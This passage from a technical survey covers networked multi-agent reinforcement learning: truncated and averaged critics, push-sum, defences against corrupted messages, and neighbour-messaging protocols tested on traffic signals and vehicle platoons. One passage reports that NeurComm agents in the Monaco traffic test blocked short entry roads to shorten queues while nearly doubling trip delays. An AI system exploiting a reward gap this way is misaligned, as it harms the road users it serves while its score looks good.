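Some systems run indefinitely, and their designers care about long-run throughput or waiting time rather than discounted reward. With average reward, Q_i is the expected sum of the differences between agent i's rewards and their long-run average. The basic argument fails here because no discount factor shrinks the later terms, so distant agents matter less only if their influence weakens as it spreads through the network.

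Let C_ij be the largest total variation distance between agent i's next-state distributions when only the state of a neighbour j changes. For j = i, agent i's own state and action may both change. For agents that are not neighbours, C_ij = 0. The interaction condition requires that, for every agent i, the coefficients C_ij sum over j to at most some ρ below 1. Under this condition, a theorem by Qu and co-workers, restated by Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows that exponential decay holds with that ρ and c = r̄/(1−ρ).

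For example, if an agent's own coefficient is 0.3 and each neighbour's is 0.2, the coefficients sum to 0.7 on a line. With rewards up to 1 in size, the limit at κ = 2 is 1.14. On a square grid the same coefficients sum to 1.1, so the theorem does not apply.

Queues fail the condition even without neighbours. An approach with 20 waiting vehicles and an empty approach cannot have the same queue five seconds later, so their next-state distributions don't overlap and C_ii is 1. C_ii is also 1 wherever an agent's action fully determines its next state. Qu and colleagues describe the condition as possibly restrictive and leave weaker ones as an open question. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the decay property, so queues may still have that property.

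Vehicles and mobile robots raise another problem because the set of agents close enough to affect each one changes over time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2021) extends Scalable Actor Critic to dependence graphs drawn at random at every step. Distant agents can be linked, but with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. A weaker form of decay then holds, and the convergence rate depends on how fast information spreads through the network.

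Occasional long links have a limited effect, as a small example shows. If a distant robot can affect agent i only through a direct link that appears with probability 0.01 in each step, the chance that it has had any effect by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, its total effect on Q_i is at most 0.83 out of a maximum of 10. The random graphs come from one fixed distribution, which keeps the transition probabilities the same over time. If the graph could change arbitrarily, these probabilities would change too, and Qu and colleagues list that case as open.

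### Policies that read neighbours' states

Letting a policy read states up to κ_π hops away reduces partial observability, but it also lets influence travel faster. In one step, a change at crossing 1 reaches the queue at crossing 2. If crossing 3 reads that queue, it may change its signal immediately, so the change has travelled two hops.

*Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* proves that when policies read states up to κ_π hops away, influence travels at most κ_π + 1 hops per step. The guaranteed decay of influence with distance therefore slows from a factor of γ per hop to γ^(1/(κ_π+1)). At γ = 0.9, the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.949 when policies read their direct neighbours' states, and to 0.965 when they read states up to two hops away. Keeping the same guarantee with κ_π = 1 takes about twice the critic radius,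 which roughly squares the size of a tabular critic when the agents are arranged in a line.

For larger networks, the paper also requires decay to outpace the growth in the number of agents at each distance. If no agent has more than Δ neighbours, the condition is (Δ−1)ρ < 1. On a line, any ρ below 1 satisfies this. On a square grid, ρ must be below 1/3, which the basic argument guarantees only if γ is below 1/3. The condition is stricter than a grid needs because it also covers branching trees, where up to 4 · 3^(d−1) agents can be d hops away, compared with 4d on a grid.

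*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gap between policies that use states within κ hops and the best product policy that uses the global state. The reward includes an entropy bonus, weighted by τ, for acting randomly. Under the paper's conditions, the gap is at most proportional to 1/(κ+1)^μ, where μ is larger when τ is larger or the agents interact more weakly. The proof starts from a policy that depends little on distant states and shows that improving it gives another such policy. The optimal policy therefore also depends little on distant states, so ignoring them lowers its value only slightly.

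Their algorithm, localized policy iteration, alternates two phases. With all policies fixed, each agent learns a truncated critic, for instance by the local update described earlier with the entropy bonus added. Then each agent repeatedly reweights its action probabilities, favouring actions with higher values given its neighbours' current draft policies. This calculation uses default states and actions for agents outside the neighbourhood. The algorithm has a guarantee on the value of the final policy, whereas Scalable Actor Critic's guarantee covers only the size of the gradient. Each round multiplies the initial error by γ, down to a floor that shrinks polynomially as κ grows.

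The theorem requires a discount factor below 0.8, a limit that Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute to their method of proof, and each agent's interaction coefficients must add up to less than 1/2. The entropy bonus must also be very large. With γ = 0.5, two actions and rewards up to 1, the result on the gap requires τ of at least 109, and the result on the algorithm requires at least 725. In a network of 20 agents, the optimal policy under these conditions picks each action with a probability within 0.0002 of one half. The theorem therefore compares the learned policy with an almost random one rather than with the best policy for the original rewards.

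The critic must also cover a much larger area than the policy. For agents on a line with γ = 0.5, policies that read two hops and a gap that shrinks as 1/(κ+1), the theorem's parameters for the local temporal-difference update require a critic radius of 60 hops, or 121 agents. In simulations of a spreading process, the algorithm also performed well outside the range that the theorem covers.

### Smaller critics and faster updates

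A κ-hop table often includes state variables that do not affect the agent's reward. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes them. It keeps only the variables that directly affect agent i's reward, the variables that affect those one step earlier, and so on out to κ hops. Suppose each of five crossings on a line records two yes-or-no values, one of which affects no queue, reward or policy. With two actions each, a full κ = 2 table has 32,768 entries, and dropping the useless values leaves 1,024. The error is at most 2r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1−γ), twice the basic limit. The agents have to learn from data which variables matter.

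Another way to shrink the critic is to replace the table with a weighted sum of features. Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a truncated table already approximates the full Q-function this way, with one feature for each group of global situations that look the same within κ hops. Using fewer features than groups adds an approximation error ε_FA to the truncation error. With the number of features fixed, a larger κ reduces the truncation error but may increase ε_FA, because the same number of features has to describe more agents.

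Their finite-sample theorem for average reward covers both errors. Its algorithm needs no separate rounds, since every agent updates its critic and actor after every step. Suppose the actor's step size falls as 1/t^a and the critic's as 1/t^b, with b between 1/2 and 1 and a between (1+b)/2 and 1. The smallest expected squared gradient found in T steps is then at most of the order of

T^(−(1−a)) + ε_FA² + ρ^(2(κ+1))

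Since a must be above 3/4, the first term falls more slowly than 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps. The last term is the error from truncation, which remains however large T gets. With ρ = 0.7, moving from κ = 1 to κ = 2 roughly halves this error, but cuts the corresponding term in the bound for Scalable Actor Critic by only 30%.

The theorem assumes the interaction condition, so it does not cover slowly changing queues. It also requires every policy to mix at a common rate and the critic's weights to stay bounded. It gives orders of magnitude without constants, so an engineer can't use it to calculate the radius needed for a target error. Like the guarantee for Scalable Actor Critic, it concerns only the size of the gradient.

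If states and actions are continuous, such as the positions and speeds of vehicles, there is no finite table to truncate. *Scalable Policy Optimization* computes its features from random cosine functions of the predicted next states in the neighbourhood. More features describe the dynamics better but make their weights harder to estimate from data. The smallest singular value of the matrix in the least-squares estimate measures how reliably the data determine the weights, and with m random features it is at most proportional to 1/(m+1). Agents need to know the local dynamics and reward functions to compute the features. The paper's guarantee also assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that learn by trial and error on a live network.

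### Neighbours' policies still move

The truncated critic mainly solves the size problem. Like a centralized critic, it also removes some noise, but the correct values for its entries still change whenever the neighbours learn.

The two-crossing game shows this if the crossings play it at every step with γ = 0.9. Suppose crossing 1 picks plan a half the time and crossing 2 picks it with probability q. At q = 0.2, the average reward is 0.6 per step, and the entry for both picking a is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. When q rises to 0.5, the average reward rises to 0.75 and the same entry should be 8.75. All four entries rise by 1.35, so comparisons between actions don't change. On a street where today's signals affect tomorrow's queues, different entries can shift by different amounts, and the ranking of actions may change.

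The guarantees deal with this drift by controlling when and how much policies change, not through the critic. In Scalable Actor Critic, no policy changes while the critics learn, and all agents then take a small step together. Resetting the tables to zero discards old values, but each table must then be learned again from scratch. Qu and colleagues suggest starting from the previous table instead but do not analyse this. Localized policy iteration also holds policies fixed during evaluation. It then takes a full improvement step, but the large entropy bonus keeps every policy close to uniform, which limits how much each policy can change.

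Zhang and colleagues' 2026 algorithm lets all policies change at every step and relies on actors learning more slowly than critics. Each actor step moves the critic's target a little, and the bound on the critic's squared error contains a term that grows with the squared ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's.

All the crossings in the network have to follow these schedules in sync. If crossing 2 changes its policy in the middle of a round while crossing 3 is still evaluating, the data for crossing 3's table come from two versions of its environment, and the proof for Scalable Actor Critic no longer applies.

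Coordination failure remains even when the critic is exact, because the true gradient can still lead both crossings to plan b.

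## Averaging value estimates with neighbours

In consensus learning, every agent estimates the value of the whole team's reward while exchanging messages only with direct neighbours, whereas a truncated critic leaves out whatever happens beyond its radius. Zhang and colleagues (2018) use consensus learning for agents that know the global state and joint action but keep their rewards private. The agents' common goal is to maximize the long-run average of the network's mean reward. Each agent updates its own critic using its private reward, then averages the critic's parameters with those of its neighbours.

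### A private correction and a shared average

Agent i's critic is Q(s,a;ω_i), where ω_i is its list of parameters. The agent also keeps a running average m_i of its own rewards. After each step it computes an error and corrects its critic with step size β:

δ_i = r_i − m_i + Q(s',a';ω_i) − Q(s,a;ω_i)

ω̃_i = ω_i + βδ_i∇Q(s,a;ω_i)

It also moves m_i a fraction β of the way towards r_i. It then sends ω̃_i to its neighbours on the communication graph and replaces its parameters by a weighted average of what it holds and receives:

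ω_i ← Σ c_ij ω̃_j

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. If the critic is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features), the average of all the errors δ_i contains the network's mean reward, so the average critic changes as a single critic trained on the team's reward would.

For the actor, agent i compares the joint action with its other options while holding everyone else's actions fixed:

A_i = Q(s,a;ω_i) − Σ π_i(b|s) Q(s,b,a_{-i};ω_i)

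The sum runs over agent i's possible actions b. The agent then changes its policy parameters by a small multiple of A_i∇log π_i(a_i|s). The agent needs to know the other agents' actions but not their policies.

Suppose that in the two-crossing game crossing 2 collects the whole reward, which is 4 when both pick a, 2 when both pick b and 0 otherwise, while crossing 1 always receives 0. Both start by picking a with probability 0.4. Without averaging, crossing 1 learns that its choice doesn't affect its own reward and stays at 0.4, while crossing 2 learns to pick a, so the mean reward is 0.8. With averaged critics, both crossings learn the familiar table of mean rewards (2, 0, 0 and 1), both learn to pick a, and the mean reward is 2.

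Agents never send their rewards, which Zhang and colleagues present as a privacy advantage. This protection is weak in some networks. If agent 1's only neighbour is agent 2, agent 2 knows everything that goes into agent 1's average. If it also knows the weights, features and step sizes, it can work out each correction agent 1 makes and, from that, agent 1's reward.

### Why the weights must balance

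Three agents on a line hold the estimates (3, 0, 0), and each link has weight 1/3. Each end agent gives its own estimate the remaining 2/3, and the middle agent gives its own 1/3. One round of averaging produces (2, 1, 0), the next (5/3, 1, 1/3), and the third (13/9, 1, 5/9). The estimates approach the average, 1, and after the first round the end agents' distance from it shrinks by a third each round.

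These are Metropolis weights, which give a link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts. Agents can compute them by telling their neighbours how many neighbours they have. If each agent instead took a plain average of its own estimate and its neighbours' estimates, the end agents would use weights of 1/2 and the estimates would settle at 6/7, because the middle agent's estimate would count for more than either end agent's.

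The convergence proof therefore requires each agent's weights to sum to 1. The weights that agents across the network give to any one agent's estimate must also sum to 1, on average over any randomness in the links. Positive weights must stay above some fixed minimum, and the weights must not depend on the current rewards. Links may fail or change at random, but averaging must reduce the expected disagreement between agents. For schemes in which randomly chosen neighbours exchange values, this last condition holds exactly when the graph is connected.

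### How fast agreement spreads

A connected graph guarantees eventual agreement, but how quickly the agents agree depends on the graph's shape. For a fixed graph with symmetric weights, the size of the slowest-fading disagreement is multiplied each round by the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of the weight matrix. This factor is 2/3 for the three-agent line. The table applies the same calculation to 25 agents.

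| Communication graph | Weight on each link | Rounds to halve the slowest-fading disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1/3 | about 130 |
| Ring | 1/3 | 33 |
| Star | 1/25 | 17 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1/5 | 9 |
| Every pair linked | 1/25 | 1 round gives full agreement |

On a long line, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of rounds. Although all agents in the star are within two links of each other, the star is slower than the grid because each outer agent's estimate moves only 1/25 of the way towards the hub's estimate per round.

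Slow averaging matters because new rewards keep pulling the estimates apart. Suppose the three agents on the line receive constant rewards of 3, 0 and 0. In each step, each agent moves its estimate of the average reward a tenth of the way towards its own reward, then averages its estimate once with its neighbours. A second algorithm by Zhang and colleagues shares average-reward estimates in this way. The estimates settle at (1.25, 1, 0.75), although the true average is 1. The difference between the two end agents, which averaging removes most slowly, remains at one sixth of the difference in their rewards and disappears only as the step size shrinks.

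On a line of 25 agents, the same step size leaves 95% of the slowest-fading difference between agents' estimates, so agents at opposite ends would learn little about each other's rewards. Reducing that difference to a sixth of its original size takes a step size of about 0.001. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues use a critic step size of 1/t^0.65, which falls to this level after about 41,000 steps. Designers can speed up agreement by averaging several times per learning step or by adding long-distance communication links, but both require more messages.

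### Convergence and its conditions

For a fixed joint policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that every agent's parameters converge, with probability 1, to the same limit. This limit is the one an ordinary temporal-difference learner would reach if it saw all the rewards. When the policies learn too, they converge to points near a local optimum, provided the critic's approximation error is small. The proof requires:

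- linear critics with bounded, independent features that cannot combine into a constant;
- bounded rewards and policies that keep every action possible;
- a system that can reach every state from every other state under any policy, without getting locked into a fixed cycle;
- step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, with the actors' steps becoming negligible compared with the critics';
- a bounded range for each agent's policy parameters.

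Linear critics make it practical to estimate the values of joint actions. In the first simulation, 20 agents with two actions each faced 20 states, so a table of values would have needed about 21 million entries, while each agent's critic had 10 parameters. The communication graph changed at random and linked about a fifth of all pairs of agents. Both decentralized algorithms reached the same average return as centralized versions that had access to every reward, although their value estimates converged more slowly. The agents' critics agreed long before the policies finished learning.

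In the second simulation, 10 agents used small neural networks to move towards their own landmarks without colliding. In 10 test runs, they came close to the centralized return, though again slightly more slowly. The centralized versions used the same kinds of critic, so these 2018 tests show that the agents lost little return by not sharing rewards directly. The tests included no independent learners, so they do not show how much averaging helped.

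A stronger objection is that each agent must observe the state and joint action of the whole network. In traffic control, an agent would rarely be able to read every queue and signal but not the other agents' rewards. Collecting the joint action at every step also requires separate network-wide communication, because the consensus messages do not provide it.

### Policies still change together

Averaging gives the critics a common target, but that target still moves whenever any agent's policy changes, and the proof again relies on actors learning more slowly than critics. In the first simulation, the actor's step size was 1/t^0.85, which is still 16% of the critic's after 10,000 steps. Information about the new policies must also cross the network before distant agents' critics reflect it, so actors need to learn more slowly when the graph mixes slowly.

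Coordination failure also remains, because averaging critics only helps the two crossings follow the gradient of the team's reward, and that gradient can still lead them to plan b. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) cites a finding by Cassano and colleagues that the method can get stuck in a suboptimal Nash equilibrium.

### Averaging targets instead of networks

Averaging the weights of two linear critics averages their predictions, but this isn't true of neural networks. Suppose a network with weights (u, v) computes u × v × x for positive x. The weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give 4x, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25x. Under partial observation, if each critic receives only its own agent's observation, averaging the critics also doesn't combine what different agents saw at the same moment.

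Varela and colleagues therefore average the critics' update targets. Their method, DNA-MARL (double networked averaging), works between training episodes. For every step of the last episode, agent i computes

y_i = r_i + γV(o_i';ω_i)

where o_i' is its next local observation and V uses a slowly updated copy of the critic. The agents average these numbers with their neighbours for K rounds. Each then trains its critic to predict the averaged target from its own observation, and trains its actor on the difference between that target and the critic's prediction. A target is one number per time step, whatever the size of the network. At longer intervals, the agents also average their critic and actor weights, which requires them to have the same kinds of observations and actions. After training, they act without communicating.

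The actor-critic tests ran five rounds of averaging (K = 5), with only one randomly chosen link active in each. The two agents on that link both replace their values with the midpoint. With three agents, each round halves the expected squared disagreement, so about 3% remains after five rounds, whereas 81% would remain with 25 agents.

The tests had two to four learning agents. In the foraging tasks, agents had to combine their strength to collect some of the fruit, and in the other three tasks they moved around landmarks or chased a target. The table gives each method's best average return during training, over 10 runs, and higher is better.

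| Task | Central critic | DNA-MARL | Critic averaging | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Guarding a landmark | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spreading out | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Chasing | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

Averaging critic weights alone did worse than independent learning on all three foraging tasks, which is consistent with the objection to deep critics. When Varela and colleagues also averaged targets, returns rose clearly on the chasing task and by a smaller amount on hard foraging. DNA-MARL nearly matched the central critic, which saw all observations and rewards during training.

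The benefit did not carry over to Q-learning, where averaging the targets made foraging results worse and the gains came from averaging network weights. Independent Q-learners scored best on the guarding and spreading-out tasks. The tests are also weak evidence about large networks, because any two agents could be linked in any round. Chu and colleagues tested ConseNet, a deep form of critic averaging, on traffic and platoon tasks. The next section covers its scores alongside those of the message-passing methods.

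Averaging actor weights pushes agents towards one shared policy, but that doesn't remove the two-crossing trap, which occurs even when the crossings have identical policies. A shared policy can also create a new problem, because if two crossings with identical observations had to pick different plans, they would succeed at most half the time.

### Spreading policy parameters by push-sum

Agents can also exchange policy parameters. In *Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each agent's policy depends on its own state, its own parameters and the parameters of agents up to κ_p hops away. An agent receives exact parameters only from direct neighbours, so it must estimate the others from relayed values.

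Agents share their estimates by push-sum, in which each agent splits its value equally among itself and its neighbours. Splitting preserves the total but gives well-connected agents too large a share. To correct this, each agent also keeps a counter, which starts at 1 and is split in the same way, and divides its value by its counter. On the three-agent line, after one round the values (3, 0, 0) become (1.5, 1.5, 0) and the counters become (5/6, 4/3, 5/6), so the estimates are 1.8, 1.125 and 0. After another round they are about 1.45, 0.98 and 0.58, again approaching 1.

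Because the policies keep changing, an agent's direct neighbours add a scaled share of each change to the values they pass on. This keeps the network's average equal to the agent's true parameters. Dai and colleagues prove that after t updates the estimation error falls at least as fast as a constant times (1 + log t)/(t − 1), where the constant grows with κ_p. They also prove that the gradient of the team's return converges to zero, which still allows poor local optima. Their model assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so only rewards link the agents. The model therefore excludes queues that flow from one crossing to the next.

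They tested the method on 10 robots travelling through 13 locations to one destination, with a penalty for sharing a path with a neighbour. Training levelled off after about 5,600 updates when policies used only the robot's own parameters (κ_p = 0), after 12,000 with κ_p = 1, and after 20,000 with κ_p = 2. Returns were substantially higher with κ_p = 1 than with κ_p = 0, and slightly higher again with κ_p = 2.

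Each robot's action preferences were 0.9 times its own parameters plus 0.1 times the average of the other robots' parameters within κ_p hops. Robots with independent parameters could represent exactly the same joint policies, so coupling must have produced the gain by changing the path of learning. It may have led the robots to a better optimum or helped them improve further before their step sizes became small, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

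Communication also grows with the number of agents, because each agent stores and sends estimates for all N agents, although its policy uses only those for agents within κ_p hops. With 39 parameters per robot, each message contains 390 numbers, but sending estimates for every agent would be impractical with large neural networks.

### Neighbours and links that send false values

Averaging makes every agent vulnerable to one agent that keeps sending a false value. If agent 3 on the three-agent line always sends 9, the other two estimates converge to 9 under repeated averaging. Updates from private rewards counteract this at first, but their effect fades as the step sizes shrink.

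Many defences use a trimmed mean, in which each agent discards the highest and lowest values it receives. Agents may discard different values, so the weights no longer balance, and a false value within the accepted range still causes bias. These methods therefore guarantee convergence only to within some distance of the correct limit. Many also require a graph property that is coNP-complete to check, so no efficient test is known for large networks.

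In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent sends its critic parameters to its neighbours, which forward them one more hop. A receiver accepts a value only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes. Suppose four agents are all linked to each other and an attacker can corrupt one transmission per step. Agent 2 gets three copies of agent 1's value, one directly, one through agent 3 and one through agent 4. At least two of them are correct, so agent 2 accepts a value when two copies match.

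To handle up to F corrupted transmissions per step across the whole network, the paper requires a number r > 2F such that every pair of agents has either at least r routes of one or two links, or at most r − 2F − 1 such routes. The pairs with at least r routes must also form a connected graph. With linear critics, every agent then converges to the same limit as without an attack. Designers can check the condition in polynomial time.

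Ordinary street networks don't meet this condition. Protecting against one corrupted transmission takes at least three routes, but two crossings have only one route between them on a line and at most two on a square grid. The communication graph would need extra links. The guarantee also holds only if all agents are honest and only the links are corrupted. If agent 1 sends a false value, all copies match and the others accept it.

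## Messages between neighbours when acting

Truncated and averaged critics help during training, but afterwards each agent usually acts on its own state alone. Neighbours can exchange messages before every action. A neighbour's state, such as its queues, reduces partial observability. A policy fingerprint, a short description of the neighbour's current policy, reduces non-stationarity. A neighbour's memory, the numbers its neural network carries from one step to the next, adds information from farther away, because the neighbour has been receiving messages too.

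### Fingerprints

An older method, hyper Q-learning, gave each agent an estimate of the other agents' policies based on their observed behaviour, but the extra inputs made the Q-function harder to learn. Foerster and colleagues used only the training step and the exploration rate. These were enough because a replay buffer contains only policies the agents have had during training, and an agent only needs to tell those apart. Every agent already knows both numbers, so this fingerprint requires no messages, but it provides no information after training ends.

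Chu and colleagues have agents send their action probabilities from the previous step as a fingerprint. In the two-crossing game, crossing 2 sends q. Crossing 1 can then learn to pick a whenever q is above 1/3, a rule that stays correct however crossing 2 changes. If q jumps from 0.2 to 0.5, crossing 1 can switch to a at the next step instead of after hundreds of tries.

On a street with queues, the fingerprint describes the neighbour's policy less completely, because it gives the neighbour's probabilities in only one state. Two policies can agree in that state and differ in all others. The fingerprint also remains useful after training, since a neighbour that probably showed green towards crossing 3 has probably sent vehicles there. So when agents with fingerprints perform better, the cause may be better observation as well as steadier learning.

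### One step of NeurComm

NeurComm, the protocol that Chu and colleagues designed, sends all three kinds of information. Before acting at step t, each agent sends its neighbours its current state, its action probabilities from step t−1 and its memory from step t−1. It can't send its current probabilities because it hasn't computed them yet. Each agent then updates its memory h_i:

h_i(t) = g( h_i(t−1), e_s(states), e_π(policies), e_h(memories) )

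The states come from the agent and its neighbours, while the policies and memories come only from the neighbours. Each encoder e is a small network layer that turns its input into a list of numbers. The agent joins the three lists end to end, which keeps their contents separate, and feeds them to g, a recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to forget. The memory had 64 numbers in the tests. A final layer turns the new memory into action probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them.

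Agents learn what to put in their memories from how it affects other agents. If crossing 3 acts badly because of a message from crossing 2, the gradient of crossing 3's error passes back through the message and adjusts crossing 2's encoders. The agents can pass these gradients to one another because they train offline.

### How old distant information is

Repeated one-hop messages eventually bring every agent information about the whole network. At step t, crossing 1 receives crossing 2's current state and its memory from step t−1. Crossing 2 computed that memory using crossing 3's state at t−1 and crossing 3's memory from t−2, which reflects crossing 4's state at t−2. Crossing 1 therefore learns crossing 3's state one step late and crossing 4's state two steps late. In general, the state of an agent d hops away arrives d−1 steps late and its fingerprint d steps late.

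If influence spread only through the queues, the messages would be just fast enough. Crossing 5's state at t−3 can affect crossing 1's queue at t+1, and crossing 1 learns about that state before it acts at t. But when crossings act on their neighbours' states, influence can travel two hops per step and arrive before the messages do.

On a 5 × 5 grid, opposite corners are eight hops apart, so information between them is seven steps old, or 35 seconds in Chu and colleagues' traffic tasks. Agents can shorten the delay by repeating the exchange before each action. With k exchanges, information from d hops away is d/k steps old, rounded up, minus one. Two exchanges cut the corner-to-corner delay to 15 seconds but double the number of messages. The information also has to fit in a memory of fixed size, so an agent may not retain the distant states it receives.

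### Traffic and platoon tests from 2020

Chu and colleagues compared six methods with the same basic network design, training each for a million steps. In IA2C, agents learn independently, but each agent's critic receives its neighbours' actions. ConseNet adds critic averaging to IA2C, and FPrint adds neighbours' fingerprints. CommNet, DIAL and NeurComm use neighbours' states and memories when acting, and NeurComm also uses their fingerprints. Each method had its own best setting for how much distant rewards count.

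Two tasks involved traffic signals, one on the 5 × 5 grid and the other on a network of 28 crossings in Monaco with two to six signal phases each. The other two tasks used a platoon of eight vehicles, each of which chose among four settings of a standard car-following controller every 0.1 seconds. In the catch-up task, the first vehicle started 60 to 80 metres back instead of the desired 20. In the slow-down task, the platoon had to brake to 15 metres per second. The table gives the average reward over 50 test episodes, and values closer to zero are better.

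| Task | NeurComm | CommNet | DIAL | IA2C | FPrint | ConseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | −136.1 | −165.1 | −214.4 | −160.2 | −155.9 | −187.5 |
| Monaco | −226.3 | −263.0 | −339.4 | −369.7 | −359.4 | −528.9 |
| Catch-up | −94.6 | −95.6 | −246.4 | −261.7 | −57.8 | −419.7 |
| Slow-down | −934.7 | −950.8 | −1112 | −2209 | −697.9 | −1038 |

NeurComm had the lowest cost on both traffic tasks, 13% below the next-best method on the grid and 14% below in Monaco. Messages did not always help, since DIAL and CommNet did worse than independent learning on the grid. Critic averaging did worse than independent learning on every task except slow-down.

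In Monaco, the reward counted only queue lengths, and NeurComm had the shortest queues. But its vehicles waited an average of 221 seconds at crossings, against 147 for IA2C, and their trips were delayed by 569 seconds, against 295. Chu and colleagues explain that the communicating agents deliberately blocked short entry roads, which kept vehicles out of the network while adding only a small queue. The messages thus helped the agents exploit a gap in the reward. On the grid, shorter queues did not conflict with shorter waits, and NeurComm also cut waiting at crossings to 68 seconds, against 376 for IA2C.

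Plain fingerprints (FPrint) performed best in both platoon tasks. In the slow-down task, FPrint crashed in 8 of 50 episodes, NeurComm in 13 and IA2C in all 50. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in tasks that are easy but need fast reactions. Delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because NeurComm sends direct neighbours' states without delay, and even at one vehicle per step, information would cross the platoon in 0.6 seconds. The larger input may also have made the policy harder to learn, but the test can't distinguish between these causes.

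A separate experiment tested two of NeurComm's changes, alone and together. The baseline summed the encoded messages and encoded states. One variant only concatenated the inputs, another only included fingerprints, and NeurComm did both. All four learned about equally well in the catch-up task. In the harder tasks, each change improved learning in some cases, and the gains added up when the changes were combined. Chu and colleagues show these results only as learning curves, without final scores.

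### What other messages leave out

An agent with many neighbours can't always keep every message separate, because a concatenated input grows with the number of neighbours and needs a fixed position for each one. Other protocols therefore compress the messages, and they differ in what information they lose.

Neither CommNet nor DIAL sends fingerprints. CommNet averages the neighbours' memories before encoding them. If the memories simply recorded queue lengths, queues of 20 and 0 would look the same as queues of 0 and 20, or 10 and 10. DIAL encodes the messages without averaging them, but then adds the result to the agent's other encoded inputs, so a large number may come from the agent's own queue or from a message.

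In graph attention, an agent takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages. It computes a score for each neighbour from its own state and that neighbour's message, then weights the message in proportion to e^score. With scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first neighbour gets a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each. The agent can change these weights from step to step, but it largely loses the content of messages with low weights. It also cannot tell which neighbour sent which message unless the messages include the sender's position.

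Mean-field methods treat all neighbours as one average neighbour. This suits networks where neighbours are interchangeable and the total load matters most. *NetWorld* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for three radio tasks with 8 to 19 agents. Each agent combines its own encoded observation with the average of its direct neighbours' encoded observations, and plans with a learned model of the environment. After pre-training on the other two tasks, the method beat four baselines while using a thirtieth as much data from the target task. The comparison does not show what the messages contributed, because the baselines also lacked the pre-training.

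| Message | What the receiver loses |
|---|---|
| Joined inputs (NeurComm) | Nothing on arrival, but the memory must compress it |
| Sum of encoded inputs (DIAL) | Which input a number came from |
| Average of memories (CommNet) | Differences between neighbours |
| Weighted average (graph attention) | Most of what low-weight neighbours sent |
| Average neighbour (mean-field) | Who the neighbours are and how they differ |
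| Intended action | The state behind the intention, and later plans |

The last row is intention sharing, in which an agent sends what it plans to do next instead of what it did before. In intention propagation, agents exchange draft policies, revise them in reply to their neighbours' drafts, and repeat this before acting. Suppose the two crossings reply by the log-linear rule with β = 5 and both drafts pick plan a with probability 0.2. Over three rounds, that probability falls to 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.01. The crossings now match 98% of the time instead of 68%, but on plan b. If they start at 0.4, the probability rises to 0.73 and then above 0.99, and they match on plan a. Exchanging intentions removes most mismatches, but the first drafts determine which plan the agents settle on. Max-plus messages avoid this problem on a chain because they carry the best payoff for each reply, not just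 the neighbour's present preference.

Messages can also help the crossings find the better plan. Suppose that crossing 1 first sends a signal, 0 or 1, and both crossings let their choice depend on it. They then play a separate two-crossing game for each signal. If both games settle on plan b, the crossings are as stuck as they would be without signals, but this happens less often. With random starting probabilities, a single game ends in plan b in 2/9 of cases, and both games do so in only 4/81, or about 5%. If at least one game ends in plan a, crossing 1 can learn to send a signal that leads to it, provided it uses both signals until the games have settled.

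### CoordLight on city networks

In *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the actor receives the states of the crossing and its four neighbours, marked by direction, and weights the neighbours by attention. The critic also receives the actions the neighbours have just chosen. The critic is not used during execution, so crossings then exchange only states.

The state has six features for each incoming lane: the numbers of stopped, entering, leaving and moving vehicles, the distance from the end of the queue to the nearest moving vehicle, and the number of vehicles close behind that vehicle. These features help a crossing predict which vehicles will join the queue during the next phase. Both networks have a memory, and during training they learn to predict the next queue lengths. All crossings use the same policy weights.

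The tests used simulated road networks from Jinan (12 crossings), Hangzhou (16) and New York (196). The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of the seven traffic patterns. MaxPressure is a fixed rule that balances traffic between incoming and outgoing lanes. CoLight uses graph attention, and Advanced-CoLight adds better state features. SocialLight estimates how much each crossing contributes to its neighbourhood's reward.

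| Method | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 2 | New York 1 | New York 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 346 | 359 | 1,507 | 1,660 |
| MaxPressure | 274 | 349 | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| CoLight | 276 | 297 | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 254 | 309 | 1,025 | not tested |
| SocialLight | 218 | 289 | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 748 | 1,039 |

CoordLight was 3% faster than SocialLight on the first New York pattern and 6% faster on the second, but it tied with DenseLight on the lighter Hangzhou pattern. Graph attention alone did not beat MaxPressure on the first New York pattern, but better state features cut CoLight's travel time by 16%. A crossing's local measurements may therefore matter as much as how it combines its neighbours' messages.

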